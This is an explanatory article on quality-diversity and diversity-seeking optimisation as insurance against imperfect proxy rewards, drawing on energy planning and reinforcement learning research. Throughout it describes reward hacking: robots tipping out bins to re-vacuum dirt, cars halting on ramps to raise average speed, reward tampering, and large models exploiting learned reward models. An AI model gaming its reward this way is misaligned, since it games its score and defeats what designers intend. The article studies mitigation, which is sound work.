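# Quality-Diversity and Diversity-Seeking Optimisation When the Reward Is Imperfect

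## Background: one best answer, several good answers, and flawed rewards

Optimisation is the search for a candidate that scores as high as possible on some measure. The candidate may be a delivery route, a wing shape, a molecule or a passage of text. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward, the candidate is a *policy*, a rule (often a neural network) that chooses an action in each situation. Ordinary optimisation returns one candidate, while quality-diversity optimisation and related methods return a collection of candidates that all score well and differ in ways somebody cares about.

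Runners-up are useful mainly because the score rarely captures exactly what the user wants. Suppose a household wants a clean home and rewards its cleaning robot for each unit of dirt it collects, because a sensor can measure dirt but cannot easily measure cleanliness. Usually, collecting more dirt makes the home cleaner. But a robot that repeatedly tips its bin onto the carpet and vacuums up the same dirt gets more reward than one that just cleans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that makes messes in order to clean them, and another that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes.

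The dirt count is the *proxy reward*, the score the optimiser maximises. The clean home is the *true objective*, what the designer or user wants, which the proxy reward captures only in part. Tipping out the bin is an *exploit*, a solution that scores well on the proxy reward because of a flaw in that reward but does poorly on the true objective. A robot that misses a corner is not an exploit, because the proxy reward correctly gives it a lower score.

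Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the gap precise. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its value on the true objective. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

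so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss. Almost every reward fails this test. If policies may randomise freely among actions, a proxy passes only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. This is a result about possibility, though. It guarantees that a bad step exists somewhere and leaves open whether a given training run will take it.

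### How a reward goes wrong

The simplest flaw in a reward is that it omits something that matters. The dirt-collecting robot gets no reward for leaving a vase upright, so it has no reason to steer around one. How much harm an omission does depends on what else the reward covers. In a toy example from Skalse and colleagues, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen never reverses the owner's true preferences. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, however, it ranks that (true value 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2).

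A proxy that leaves nothing out can do the same damage if its weights are wrong. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. The proxy then scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3. If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, the same equal rewards would be harmless. An owner who has only a rough idea of what a clean kitchen is worth can't tell whether the equal rewards are harmful.

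A proxy may also measure a different quantity from the one intended, or measure the right quantity in only some of the places that matter. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a highway, with short commutes as the true objective and high average speed as the proxy. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), and five of them produced policies with low true reward. These included one of the four proxies with bad weights and three of the four that used the wrong quantities, though nine cases are too few to establish a general rule. More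 troubling, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated in most of the nine cases, so a strong correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

Random noise is a milder problem until an optimiser selects for the highest score. If a thousand equally good candidates have scores with normally distributed errors, the winner will be the one with the largest positive error, and its score will be about three standard deviations above its true value. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that human judgements, which supply many modern rewards, carry this kind of noise and are also inconsistent.

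Many rewards are now learned, with a model trained on examples or human ratings to estimate how good an output is. The estimate can be accurate on familiar inputs and very wrong elsewhere. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition that assumes the proxy correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that some reference policy visits, but assumes nothing about the rest. Optimising the proxy tends to push a policy towards those other situations and actions, where the proxy may be wrong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a higher proxy reward typically means better output early in a large language model's training. Later, as outputs move away from the reward model's training data, the score depends mostly on surface features that usually accompany quality.

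Finally, the system may interfere with the reward itself. Every reward is computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or in memory, and the system may be able to reach that place. For example, a robot that can reach its own dirt counter can shake it to change the reading. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of the general problem, since the tampered score is another proxy that no longer matches the true objective.

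*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour from across the field. It concludes that large models trained on internet data still exploit their rewards, in some cases more effectively than earlier systems did.

### What counts as a good and diverse set

Fix a margin $\varepsilon$, and let $\tilde{R}^*$ be the best proxy reward that any solution achieves. The *near-optimal set* is every solution whose proxy reward lies within that margin of the best:

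$$\{\, x : \tilde{R}(x) \ge \tilde{R}^* - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Accepting a slightly lower score on the stated objective can allow a large gain on something the objective omits. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-variable problem in which the modeller maximises $x_1$ but has left out a second concern, the size of $x_2$. The unique optimum is (100, 1). Accepting a 1% loss in $x_1$ also allows (99, 100), where $x_2$ is a hundred times larger. They constructed the example to show that such gains are possible, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

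Near-optimal sets tend to be very large, or even infinite, and full of near-copies. A diverse set is a selection whose members differ on chosen features. Its members can be "good" in two senses. In the first, every member must come close to the best overall score. In the second, which is the usual one in quality diversity, every member must be the best of its own kind, however that kind compares with others. For example, the fastest heavy robot belongs in the collection even if every light robot is faster. Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, insist on the second sense. They aim to cover the whole range of possible behaviours and find the best performer in each part of it, even where that performer is not very good.

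The members of a diverse set are complete alternatives, and somebody chooses among them. This distinguishes the set from random exploration and from ensembles, which also involve variety. Training by trial and error normally includes some random exploration, because a learner has to try unusual actions to discover which ones work, but that variety is temporary and the trainer keeps one policy at the end. An ensemble keeps several models but averages their outputs into a single answer. Averaging is sensible for predicting tomorrow's temperature, but if some models tell a robot to go left around a pillar and others tell it to go right, a robot that follows the average will hit the pillar.

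The Pareto front is a closer relative, since it is also a set of good and varied answers. Given several objectives, say cost and pollution, it consists of the solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. But these solutions vary only on objectives the modeller has already written down, and a solution that is slightly worse on all of those is discarded even if it is far better on something the modeller left out. Viens and colleagues sensibly reserve alternative solutions for concerns that nobody foresaw or that are hard to model, such as how a public utility commission will rank the plans. If the second concern is known in advance and an optimiser can handle it, multi-objective methods are available.

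### Two origins

Operations researchers were the first to address this problem. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, objected to using planning models to find "the answer". Public planning involves considerations that the models omit, so even a multi-objective analysis may reject the best plan as inferior. Brill wanted planners to use optimisation to produce alternatives for people to evaluate and elaborate. This idea grew into a practice called modelling to generate alternatives, which has revived over the past fifteen years or so, mainly among people planning future electricity grids.

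The other origin is evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions by random variation and selection. Researchers there wanted diversity because their algorithms tended to converge early on one kind of solution and get stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards each candidate only for behaving unlike those before it. Novelty alone doesn't push towards quality, so in a companion paper, *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), they had simulated creatures compete on speed only against creatures of similar build. If all creatures compete together, a promising body plan can die out because an unrelated one is faster. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, simplified the idea into MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the space of features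 into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. Pugh and colleagues named this family of algorithms "quality diversity". Mouret's page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists recent uses of MAP-Elites, including Google's AlphaEvolve, a system for mathematical discovery, and the search for adversarial prompts against Meta's Llama 3 language model.

### Better search and insurance against a wrong reward

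The two traditions wanted diversity for different reasons, and the evidence for one reason does not carry over to the other.

The evolutionary researchers had a *search benefit* in mind, meaning that keeping varied candidates helps the optimiser find better ones. In one experiment Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a robot in a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the goal. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved the hard maze in 3 runs out of 40, selecting at random in 4, and novelty search in 39. This advantage depended on the maze being enclosed. When they opened it up so that robots could wander off into empty space, there were endless pointless ways to be novel, and novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, against 2 for selecting on closeness to the goal. Mouret and Clune found a similar benefit on a small pattern-recognition task, where, in data they called preliminary,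 the best network from MAP-Elites beat the best from an algorithm that selected for performance alone. The ancestry of good solutions included long detours through quite different regions of the map, via intermediate solutions that a narrower search would have discarded. Diversity does not always improve the best solution, however. In their creature experiments, Lehman and Stanley found that local competition gave more variety but a less fit best creature, since a fixed-size population that explores many niches has fewer members in each.

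In all of these experiments, the highest scores go to solutions that really are good. The maze score misleads the search about the route, but a robot with full marks has reached the goal. The household's dirt counter, however, gives its highest score to the robot that empties its bin on the carpet, and a better search will find that robot sooner. Pan and colleagues likewise found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The search benefit may therefore do harm when the reward is flawed.

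Brill wanted a *hedging benefit*. If the reward is wrong in a way nobody has yet identified, a set of different high scorers may contain one that is good by the true objective, and a *later check* (a trial, a label, a human judgement, or anything else other than the proxy reward) can pick it out. Engineers do this when they choose from a finished collection by looks or ease of manufacture, neither of which was in the cost function. The collection can also help if requirements change, because it may already contain a suitable design.

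The three-room house shows when the hedge works and when it fails. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, and cleaning extra rooms carries no penalty. Four plans then tie for the best proxy reward: the attic alone, the attic with either of the other rooms, and all three rooms. Their true values are 1, 2, 2 and 3. An optimiser that returns one answer may return any of them, while an owner who gets all four and inspects the house afterwards will choose the last. The hedge fails if the battery lasts only long enough for either the attic or the other two rooms. The attic, worth 1, is then the only top-scoring plan. Cleaning the other two rooms is worth 2 but earns no proxy reward, so no reasonable margin would include it.

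A high score is also poor protection against exploits, because exploits score highly too. Skalse and colleagues proved that considering only policies that do sufficiently well on a proxy is not enough to make the proxy safe. A near-optimal set can therefore contain both genuine solutions and exploits that the proxy reward cannot distinguish.

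## Deciding whether a set is worth having

A near-optimal set that may contain exploits is useful only if someone can find a good solution in it. This requires three things. At least one truly good solution must lie above the *quality floor*, the minimum proxy reward for staying in the set. The members must fail for different reasons, so that one flaw in the reward need not affect them all. Finally, a later check must be able to distinguish the good members from the bad ones with the resources the user has.

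### Four plans and a quality floor

Suppose there are four possible plans, and that the proxy reward and the true value use the same scale.

| Plan | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 98 | 90 |
| C | 97 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 95 |

An ordinary optimiser returns A, which has a true value of 20. A quality floor of 95 keeps A, B and C, and a user who later checks them and picks out B gets 90. That user gains 70 points of true value and gives up two points of proxy reward. The same floor discards D, the best plan. Lowering the floor to 80 would admit D, but here that adds only five points of true value, and in a realistic problem it would also admit many mediocre plans that somebody would have to check.

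Without any check, the user can only pick at random from A, B and C, for an average of about 47. This beats taking A, but only because A's true value is so low. If A and B swapped true values, the top scorer would be worth 90 and a random pick would still average about 47. So most of the benefit comes from the check.

If the proxy reward never differs from the true value by more than $b$ in either direction, a floor set $2b$ below the best score is certain to keep the truly best solution. That solution may score $b$ too low and the top scorer $b$ too high, so their proxy rewards differ by at most $2b$. This rule is useful when the reward is slightly wrong everywhere, but useless when the reward has a serious exploit. Plan A's score is 80 points too high, so the margin would have to be 160, which excludes nothing.

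Measuring the floor from the best score found also lets an exploit push good solutions out of the set. Suppose we add a plan E that scores 120 but is worth nothing. With a margin of five, the floor rises from 95 to 115 and only E survives. The higher an exploit scores, the more good solutions it removes. A fixed floor avoids this problem but requires knowing beforehand what a decent solution should score.

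### Members that fail together

Suppose a set has five members and each has a probability of 0.2 of being sound, meaning good by the true objective. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

If the five members are either all sound or all unsound, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.2, the same as for a single member. Adding more members of the same kind does not help. Twenty would still give 0.2, whereas twenty independent members would give almost 0.99. If the five instead form two independent families, each either all sound or all unsound, the chance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the set hedges only as well as two independent members.

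Solutions can look very different and still fail together. Five cleaning robots might take different routes through the house but all tip out their bins on the carpet at the end. Asking what error in the reward would make each one a bad choice is a better way to count alternatives than comparing routes. If the answer is the same for all five, they count as one alternative.

Members that complement each other can also do better than independent ones. If there are five equally likely goals, one of which must be the true one, and each of the five members suits a different goal, then the set is certain to contain a sound member, even though each member has only a 0.2 chance of being sound.

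### Repeated attempts at an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, studied a problem of this last type. Exactly one option is right, and the agent has beliefs about which one it is and keeps trying until it succeeds. For example, a doctor who does not know which illness a patient has prescribes a medicine, and tries again the following week if it fails. The agent has no memory, so it picks from the same probabilities on every attempt, whatever has already failed.

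Let $p_i$ be the agent's belief that option $i$ is the right one, and $\pi_i$ the probability with which it picks that option on each attempt. If option $i$ is right, the agent needs $1/\pi_i$ attempts on average, just as someone waiting for a six on a fair die needs six throws on average. Averaging over the beliefs gives

$$\text{expected tries} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

To minimise this while keeping the probabilities summing to one, add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero:

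$$-\frac{p_i}{\pi_i^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i}{\lambda}}.$$

The second derivative, $2p_i/\pi_i^3$, is positive, so this is a minimum. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every option, the best memoryless agent picks each option with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that option, and it needs $\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2$ tries on average.

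Suppose an agent has three options, with beliefs 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49. The square roots of the beliefs are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2, so the agent should pick the options with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and it needs 121/49, or about 2.47, tries on average. Choosing uniformly takes 3. Matching the beliefs also takes 3, because every term in the sum is then 1. Always picking the favourite is worst, because the agent never succeeds with probability 13/49, which makes the expected number of tries infinite.

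Now give the agent a memory. If it starts with the likeliest option and goes down the list, it needs

$$\frac{36}{49}\cdot 1 + \frac{9}{49}\cdot 2 + \frac{4}{49}\cdot 3 = \frac{66}{49} \approx 1.35$$

tries. Even going through the list in a random order takes only 2, which beats the best that any memoryless agent can do. Eysenbach and Levine concede that the memoryless assumption is strong, and defend it for cases where failing at a task gives no information about what the true task might be. That defence seems weak here, because they also assume that each option solves exactly one task, and so a failure always rules out the option just tried. Where anybody can keep a record of failures, the argument favours an ordered set over randomness.

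### Guarantees against a changed reward

Eysenbach and Levine derived the square-root rule to explain the success of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy to maximise its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. When there is a single choice to make, the trained policy picks each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, where $r(a)$ is the action's reward. If the reward is half the logarithm of the belief, this is exactly the square-root rule. They tested this on ten random problems with five options each, and training converged to the policy that needs the fewest tries. In practice, someone would have to build that reward from the beliefs, and their general proof shows only that a suitable reward exists.

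Their other result bears more directly on wrong rewards. They imagine an adversary who looks at the policy and then replaces the reward $r$ with the worst alternative from a certain set. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) \;=\; \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{R} = \{\, r(s,a) - \log q(a \mid s) \,\}.$$

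Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy bonus, and $q$ can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as optimising for the worst reward in $\mathcal{R}$.

This guarantee doesn't help when the designer's reward is too high for some action. A probability is at most 1, so $-\log q$ is never negative, and every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ is at least as high as the original for every action. In an example from the paper, one action has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 1. Maximum-entropy training picks the first about 73% of the time. The adversary's worst reply adds 0.31 to the first action and 1.31 to the second, so both give 2.31, and the policy is guaranteed at least that much. Always picking the first action would guarantee only 2. But suppose the first action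 is an exploit with a true value of 0. Every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ gives it at least 2, so the true reward is outside the set, and the policy still picks the exploit 73% of the time with no guarantee about the result.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restated the result for a set of rewards they describe as not too much smaller than the original. Roughly, the average of $\log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) - \tilde{r}(s,a)}$ over the situations the policy visits must stay below a constant, where $\tilde{r}$ is the changed reward. Because of the exponential, a large cut to the reward for even one action breaks the condition if the policy often visits that situation. Correcting for an exploit usually requires a large cut, so the theorem is better suited to rewards with modest errors.

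The 2021 paper also covers changes in how the world responds to actions. In one experiment, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and then a barrier was put in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy spread its attempts over many routes and often got round it. The formal guarantee for such changes requires a fairly heavy weight on entropy and training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the user cares about. But Eysenbach and Levine found in 2019 that, when the reward changes, a heavier weight shrinks the set of rewards covered. Policies trained to stay above a quality floor have a separate robustness theorem.

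### Regret for a set of policies

The theorems above rate one randomised policy, and the robot that spreads its attempts over many routes will sometimes choose a blocked one. A person holding the routes as a list could look at the barrier first. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define a measure for that situation. Let $u$ range over the environments that might turn out to be real, let $V_u^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $u$, and let $V_u^*$ be the best value any policy could achieve there. The *portfolio regret* of a set $\Pi$ is

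$$\mathrm{Regret}(\Pi) = \sup_{u}\Big(V_u^* - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_u^\pi\Big),$$

the largest loss, over all environments, from having to use the best member of the set instead of the ideal policy. The lowest regret that any set of at most $k$ policies can reach measures what a set of that size could be worth.

One example is an actuator, a motorised part, with an unknown slip $p$ between 0 and 1. The user picks a calibration $c$ from the multiples of one eighth, and the part then works with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration is 1/2, with a regret of 1/4. The set {0, 1/2, 1} reduces the regret to 1/16, and five evenly spaced calibrations reduce it to 1/64. The pair {1/4, 3/4} also has a regret of 1/16, so two well-placed calibrations can do as well as three. Rating the members of a set one at a time is not enough to work out the set's quality, because the pair {0, 1} has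 a regret of 1/4 although each member alone has a regret of 1.

Engelen and colleagues assume that the reward is known and only the environment's dynamics are uncertain, but the same formula works if $u$ ranges over possible true rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot has enough battery to clean either the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, or the kitchen, worth somewhere between 1 and 4 to the owner. Committing to either plan risks a regret of up to 1.5. Keeping both plans, and choosing once the owner knows what the kitchen is worth, reduces the regret to zero. This works because somebody has already identified the uncertain weight. A portfolio with zero calculated regret gives no assurance against an exploit that nobody has thought of, because the candidate rewards don't account for it.

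The definition also assumes that somebody selects the best member, and ignores the effort of identifying it. In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure, Engelen and colleagues measured a regret of 14.28 for one policy, 3.86 for two and 0.80 for ten. Adding the second policy produced most of the improvement, which is somewhat encouraging for users who can check only a few. Identifying the best member by trial and error got slower as the set grew. With ten policies, only about half of the runs had found the best one after 10,000 trials, but by then the recommended policy was almost as good. Finding the best portfolio is computationally intractable in general, so these figures come from an approximate method that groups similar policies and keeps one from each group.

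### Modelling to generate alternatives

Portfolio regret requires a list of possible environments or rewards, which planners often can't write down. Modelling to generate alternatives doesn't require this list. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version of the method, which Brill and colleagues introduced in 1982 and DeCarolis applied to energy models in 2011.

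Suppose a town needs 100 units of electricity, and a unit costs 50 from gas, 52 from wind and 56 from solar. The planner first finds the plan with the lowest cost, which is all gas at 5,000. Next, the planner chooses a cost margin, say 5%, and adds a constraint that no plan may cost more than 5,250. Instead of minimising cost again, the planner then minimises the use of whatever sources earlier plans relied on. Minimising gas gives an all-wind plan at 5,200. Minimising gas and wind together then gives as much solar as the budget allows, about 42 units, with gas supplying the rest. The planner now has three plans that differ by at most 5% in cost but would prompt quite different public debates.

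The plans under the cost cap form a near-optimal set, with the margin measured as a percentage of the lowest cost. With a 1% margin, the first alternative in the example would still be three-quarters gas. The procedure is easy to run with existing software. PyPSA's *Modelling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* documents a function that re-optimises a solved energy network with a new objective under a cost cap.

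The procedure favours extreme plans because each search pushes some technology as far up or down as the cost cap allows, so a planner who sees only the results may never see a compromise. Pedersen and colleagues instead map the whole near-optimal space. In a linear model, any blend of two plans within the cost cap is also within it, so the space is a solid shape with flat faces. Their method searches outwards from each face of the shape found so far until the shape stops growing, then samples plans evenly from inside it. In their study of the European electricity system, they sampled half a million plans and found slightly more expensive ones that did better on land use, speed of construction and equality between countries. On their hardware, the method could handle about ten quantities at a time, such as total wind or total solar capacity, and it does not work for models with all-or-nothing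 decisions.

### How wide to set the margin

Modellers had usually allowed a cost margin of 10–30% on little evidence. The best available was a set of interviews in Switzerland in which people said they would accept 30% higher costs for the sake of other goals. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) used a cost-minimising model of the UK electricity system from 1990 to 2014, with historical costs and demand as far as records allowed, and compared the cheapest plan with the power stations the UK actually built.

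The real transition cost 16% more than the model's optimum when the model discounted future costs at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. Errors in the historical data might have explained the gap, so Trutnevyte ran the model 500 times at each rate with varied costs, demand and technical assumptions. The excess was 13–23% at the lower rate and 9–17% at the higher one, hence the overall range of 9–23%. A planner who used the same model in 1990 with a 5% margin would have excluded the path the country took.

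Trutnevyte then used the largest deviations, 23% and 17%, as margins for generating alternatives. These margins are reasonable for describing possible futures, but a planner looking for *good* alternatives doesn't necessarily need the same ones, because the gap has at least two causes. One is that people pursued aims the model left out. The regulator wanted new companies in a market dominated by coal and let electricity suppliers pass the cost of new gas plants on to customers, despite evidence that these plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. Later, climate policy brought in renewables. A margin is meant to allow for aims like these, but not for money lost to wrong forecasts, which is the other cause. The model had perfect foresight, so its results accounted for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the 2008 crisis, which investors could not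 anticipate. The study doesn't separate the two causes in its 9–23% range. It also covers only one country and one sector, during an unusual period of liberalisation.

Later evidence points to even larger gaps. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Fossas-Tenas and colleagues in which European electricity systems ended up more than 40% away from the cost optimum over 30 years. Typical margins are still far smaller, such as the 10% used in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), on importing fuels made with renewable electricity. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025), on the Arctic town of Longyearbyen, cites the UK result and deliberately uses a wider margin than is common in country-level studies,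 so that residents could consider very different systems.

Simply widening the margin makes the set too large to search. Trutnevyte generated 500 plans within the margin, in which the capacity of coal, gas, nuclear and other major sources varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts, and remarked that one of them would match the real transition only by sheer luck. Trutnevyte recommends using such sets mainly to find bounds, such as the least and the most nuclear power in any affordable plan.

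Schricker and colleagues suggest exploring several margins and choosing one after seeing how much freedom each adds. They planned the energy supply of an industrial site in Germany under seven scenarios for future energy and carbon prices, and kept only plans that stayed within a chosen percentage of the best possible cost in *every* scenario. This is stricter than low portfolio regret, which requires only that some member do well in each scenario. A set of specialists can achieve lower regret, but it depends on a later check to pick the right one. In a set like Schricker and colleagues', any plan stays close to the best possible cost, at least within the seven scenarios.

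The plan with the smallest worst-case loss was never more than 2.2% above the best possible cost, whereas plans optimised for a single scenario could be up to 30.9% above it in another. With a tolerance of 3.5%, technology capacities could range on average about 60% as widely as with a tolerance of 10%. In linear models like this one, each extra percentage point widens a capacity's range by no more than the point before it, so a modest margin gives much of the available variety. But much of that variety was surplus capacity, equipment that a plan buys beyond what it needs and hardly ever runs. This equipment may be useful as a reserve, but two plans that differ only in their idle boilers will be wrong in the same circumstances, so a planner gains very little by counting them as alternatives.

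## Choosing what counts as a different solution

In quality-diversity optimisation, the user decides in advance what counts as a different solution by choosing a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of measured features that summarises how a solution behaves. For example, two energy plans that differ only in their idle boilers are different if the planner compares equipment but the same if the planner compares the fuels burned. MAP-Elites and similar algorithms keep one solution, called an *elite*, in each cell of the descriptor space, and the whole collection is called the *archive*.

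The choice of descriptor determines which flaws in the reward the archive can protect against. Suppose a cleaning robot can start in the kitchen or the bedroom. From either room it can clean as intended for a reward of 100, or use the bin-tipping exploit for 150. If the descriptor is the starting room, tipping wins in both cells and the archive holds two exploits. Dividing the house into more starting positions only adds exploits. If the descriptor is how often the robot empties its bin indoors, the robot that cleans as intended has its own cell, and no tipping robot can displace it.

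A designer who already knew about the bin would probably just penalise emptying it. Descriptors are more useful when the designer suspects that a feature matters but doesn't know how much or in which direction.

### Hand-chosen and generic features

Most descriptors are a few numbers that an expert picked. For robots in mazes, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) used the robot's final position. For walking robots, a common choice is the share of time each foot touches the ground, which separates walking from hopping. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) evolved small programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer. It described each program by the share of memory it touches and by its code length multiplied by its average lifespan.

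Such features take little compute, are easy to interpret, and work well if the expert correctly predicts what will go wrong. For example, a collection of gaits that use each leg to different degrees is useful when a leg breaks. But a hand-chosen descriptor captures only the differences the expert thought of. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, two robots that finish in the same spot share a cell even if one of them knocked over a vase on the way.

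The opposite approach is to record everything, for instance the full sequence of actions. Nobody has to guess the reward's flaw in advance, because any exploit that requires different actions gets a different descriptor. But so does almost any other change in the actions. Twenty moves in four directions allow over a trillion sequences, many of which differ only in whether the robot turned left one step earlier. An archive built on them can fill up with slight variations on one exploit.

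Even with well-chosen features, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With 25 divisions per feature, two features give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and ten give about 95 trillion. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires substantial storage when every cell has to hold a large neural network.

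### Features computed from trajectories

A program can also learn the descriptor from a record of what each solution did. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) presents AURORA, which uses an autoencoder to compress a robot's sensor readings into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. AURORA alternates between searching and retraining the autoencoder on the solutions found so far, and it recomputes all their descriptors after each retraining.

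The result depends on which readings the autoencoder receives. If it receives only the final state, a robot that tipped out its bin and vacuumed up the dirt again may look the same as one that never tipped it. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) extends the method to encode readings from the whole episode. An autoencoder also preserves whatever varies most, even if it is irrelevant. If a robot's camera faces a window, the descriptor might sort its policies by the traffic outside.

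Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each combination of situation $s$ and action $a$, with later visits counting for less. In a fully observable environment this identifies the policy completely, but it is far too large to use as a descriptor. AutoQD therefore computes $D$ random cosine features of each visited pair,

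$$\phi_i(s,a) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_i \cdot [s;a] + b_i),$$

with random $w_i$ and $b_i$, and averages them over the policy's visits. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proved that distances between these averages approach a standard distance between the occupancy measures as the number of samples and features grows. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the archive's policies vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher scores, and uses those directions as the descriptor.

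The AutoQD experiments covered six simulated movement tasks, with three runs each. Each method's policies were sorted into an archive by hand-chosen features, and the elites' scores were added up to give the *QD score*. AutoQD had the highest QD score on all six tasks, beating even a search that used those same features. On a four-legged robot, AutoQD scored about 3.6 million and that search about 1.8 million. However, AutoQD lost on two tasks on a measure that multiplies diversity by average score. In one, it found many ways for a running robot to slide slowly forward with small joint movements, which were novel but not very useful. In the other, its features overemphasised a walking robot's feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

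When the reward is flawed, the top-scoring policies may be exploits. Weighting policies by score would then make the descriptor mostly capture how exploits differ from one another.

Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, use a fixed formula instead of a learned one. The *signature* of a path is a list of integrals. The first ones give the net change in each coordinate, and the next ones also depend on the order of the changes:

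$$s_{ij} = \int_{0<u_1<u_2<1} \dot{X}^i(u_1)\,\dot{X}^j(u_2)\,du_1\,du_2.$$

Here $\dot{X}^i$ is the rate of change of coordinate $i$. A robot that goes one metre east and then one metre north has $s_{\text{east,north}} = 1$ and $s_{\text{north,east}} = 0$. If it goes north first, the two values swap, although it finishes in the same place.

Feiden and colleagues compared two descriptors on a cart that has to balance a pole, each with a 625-cell archive. Final position and pole angle produced 612 solutions, while signatures, with 155 numbers per path, produced 127. They then changed gravity and pole length in 400 combinations, took the best member of each archive for each combination, and added up the scores. The signature archive scored 102,199 and the final-position archive 58,655, so the signature archive was much more robust with a fifth as many members. Presumably the cart's final position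 is a poor guide to how well a policy would balance a longer pole. But 48 policies from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 101,459, almost the same as the signature archive, and Feiden and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal.

### Asking people what looks different

People can often recognise a difference that they can't write down as a formula. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, train a descriptor on such judgements. An evaluator sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The descriptor maps each solution to a point $z$, usually in two dimensions. If the evaluator picks the second, training reduces

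$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the second point is closer to the first than the third is, by at least $m$. Early solutions are mostly poor, so judgements about them may not carry over to better ones. The method therefore collects judgements in four rounds, the last of them halfway through the search.

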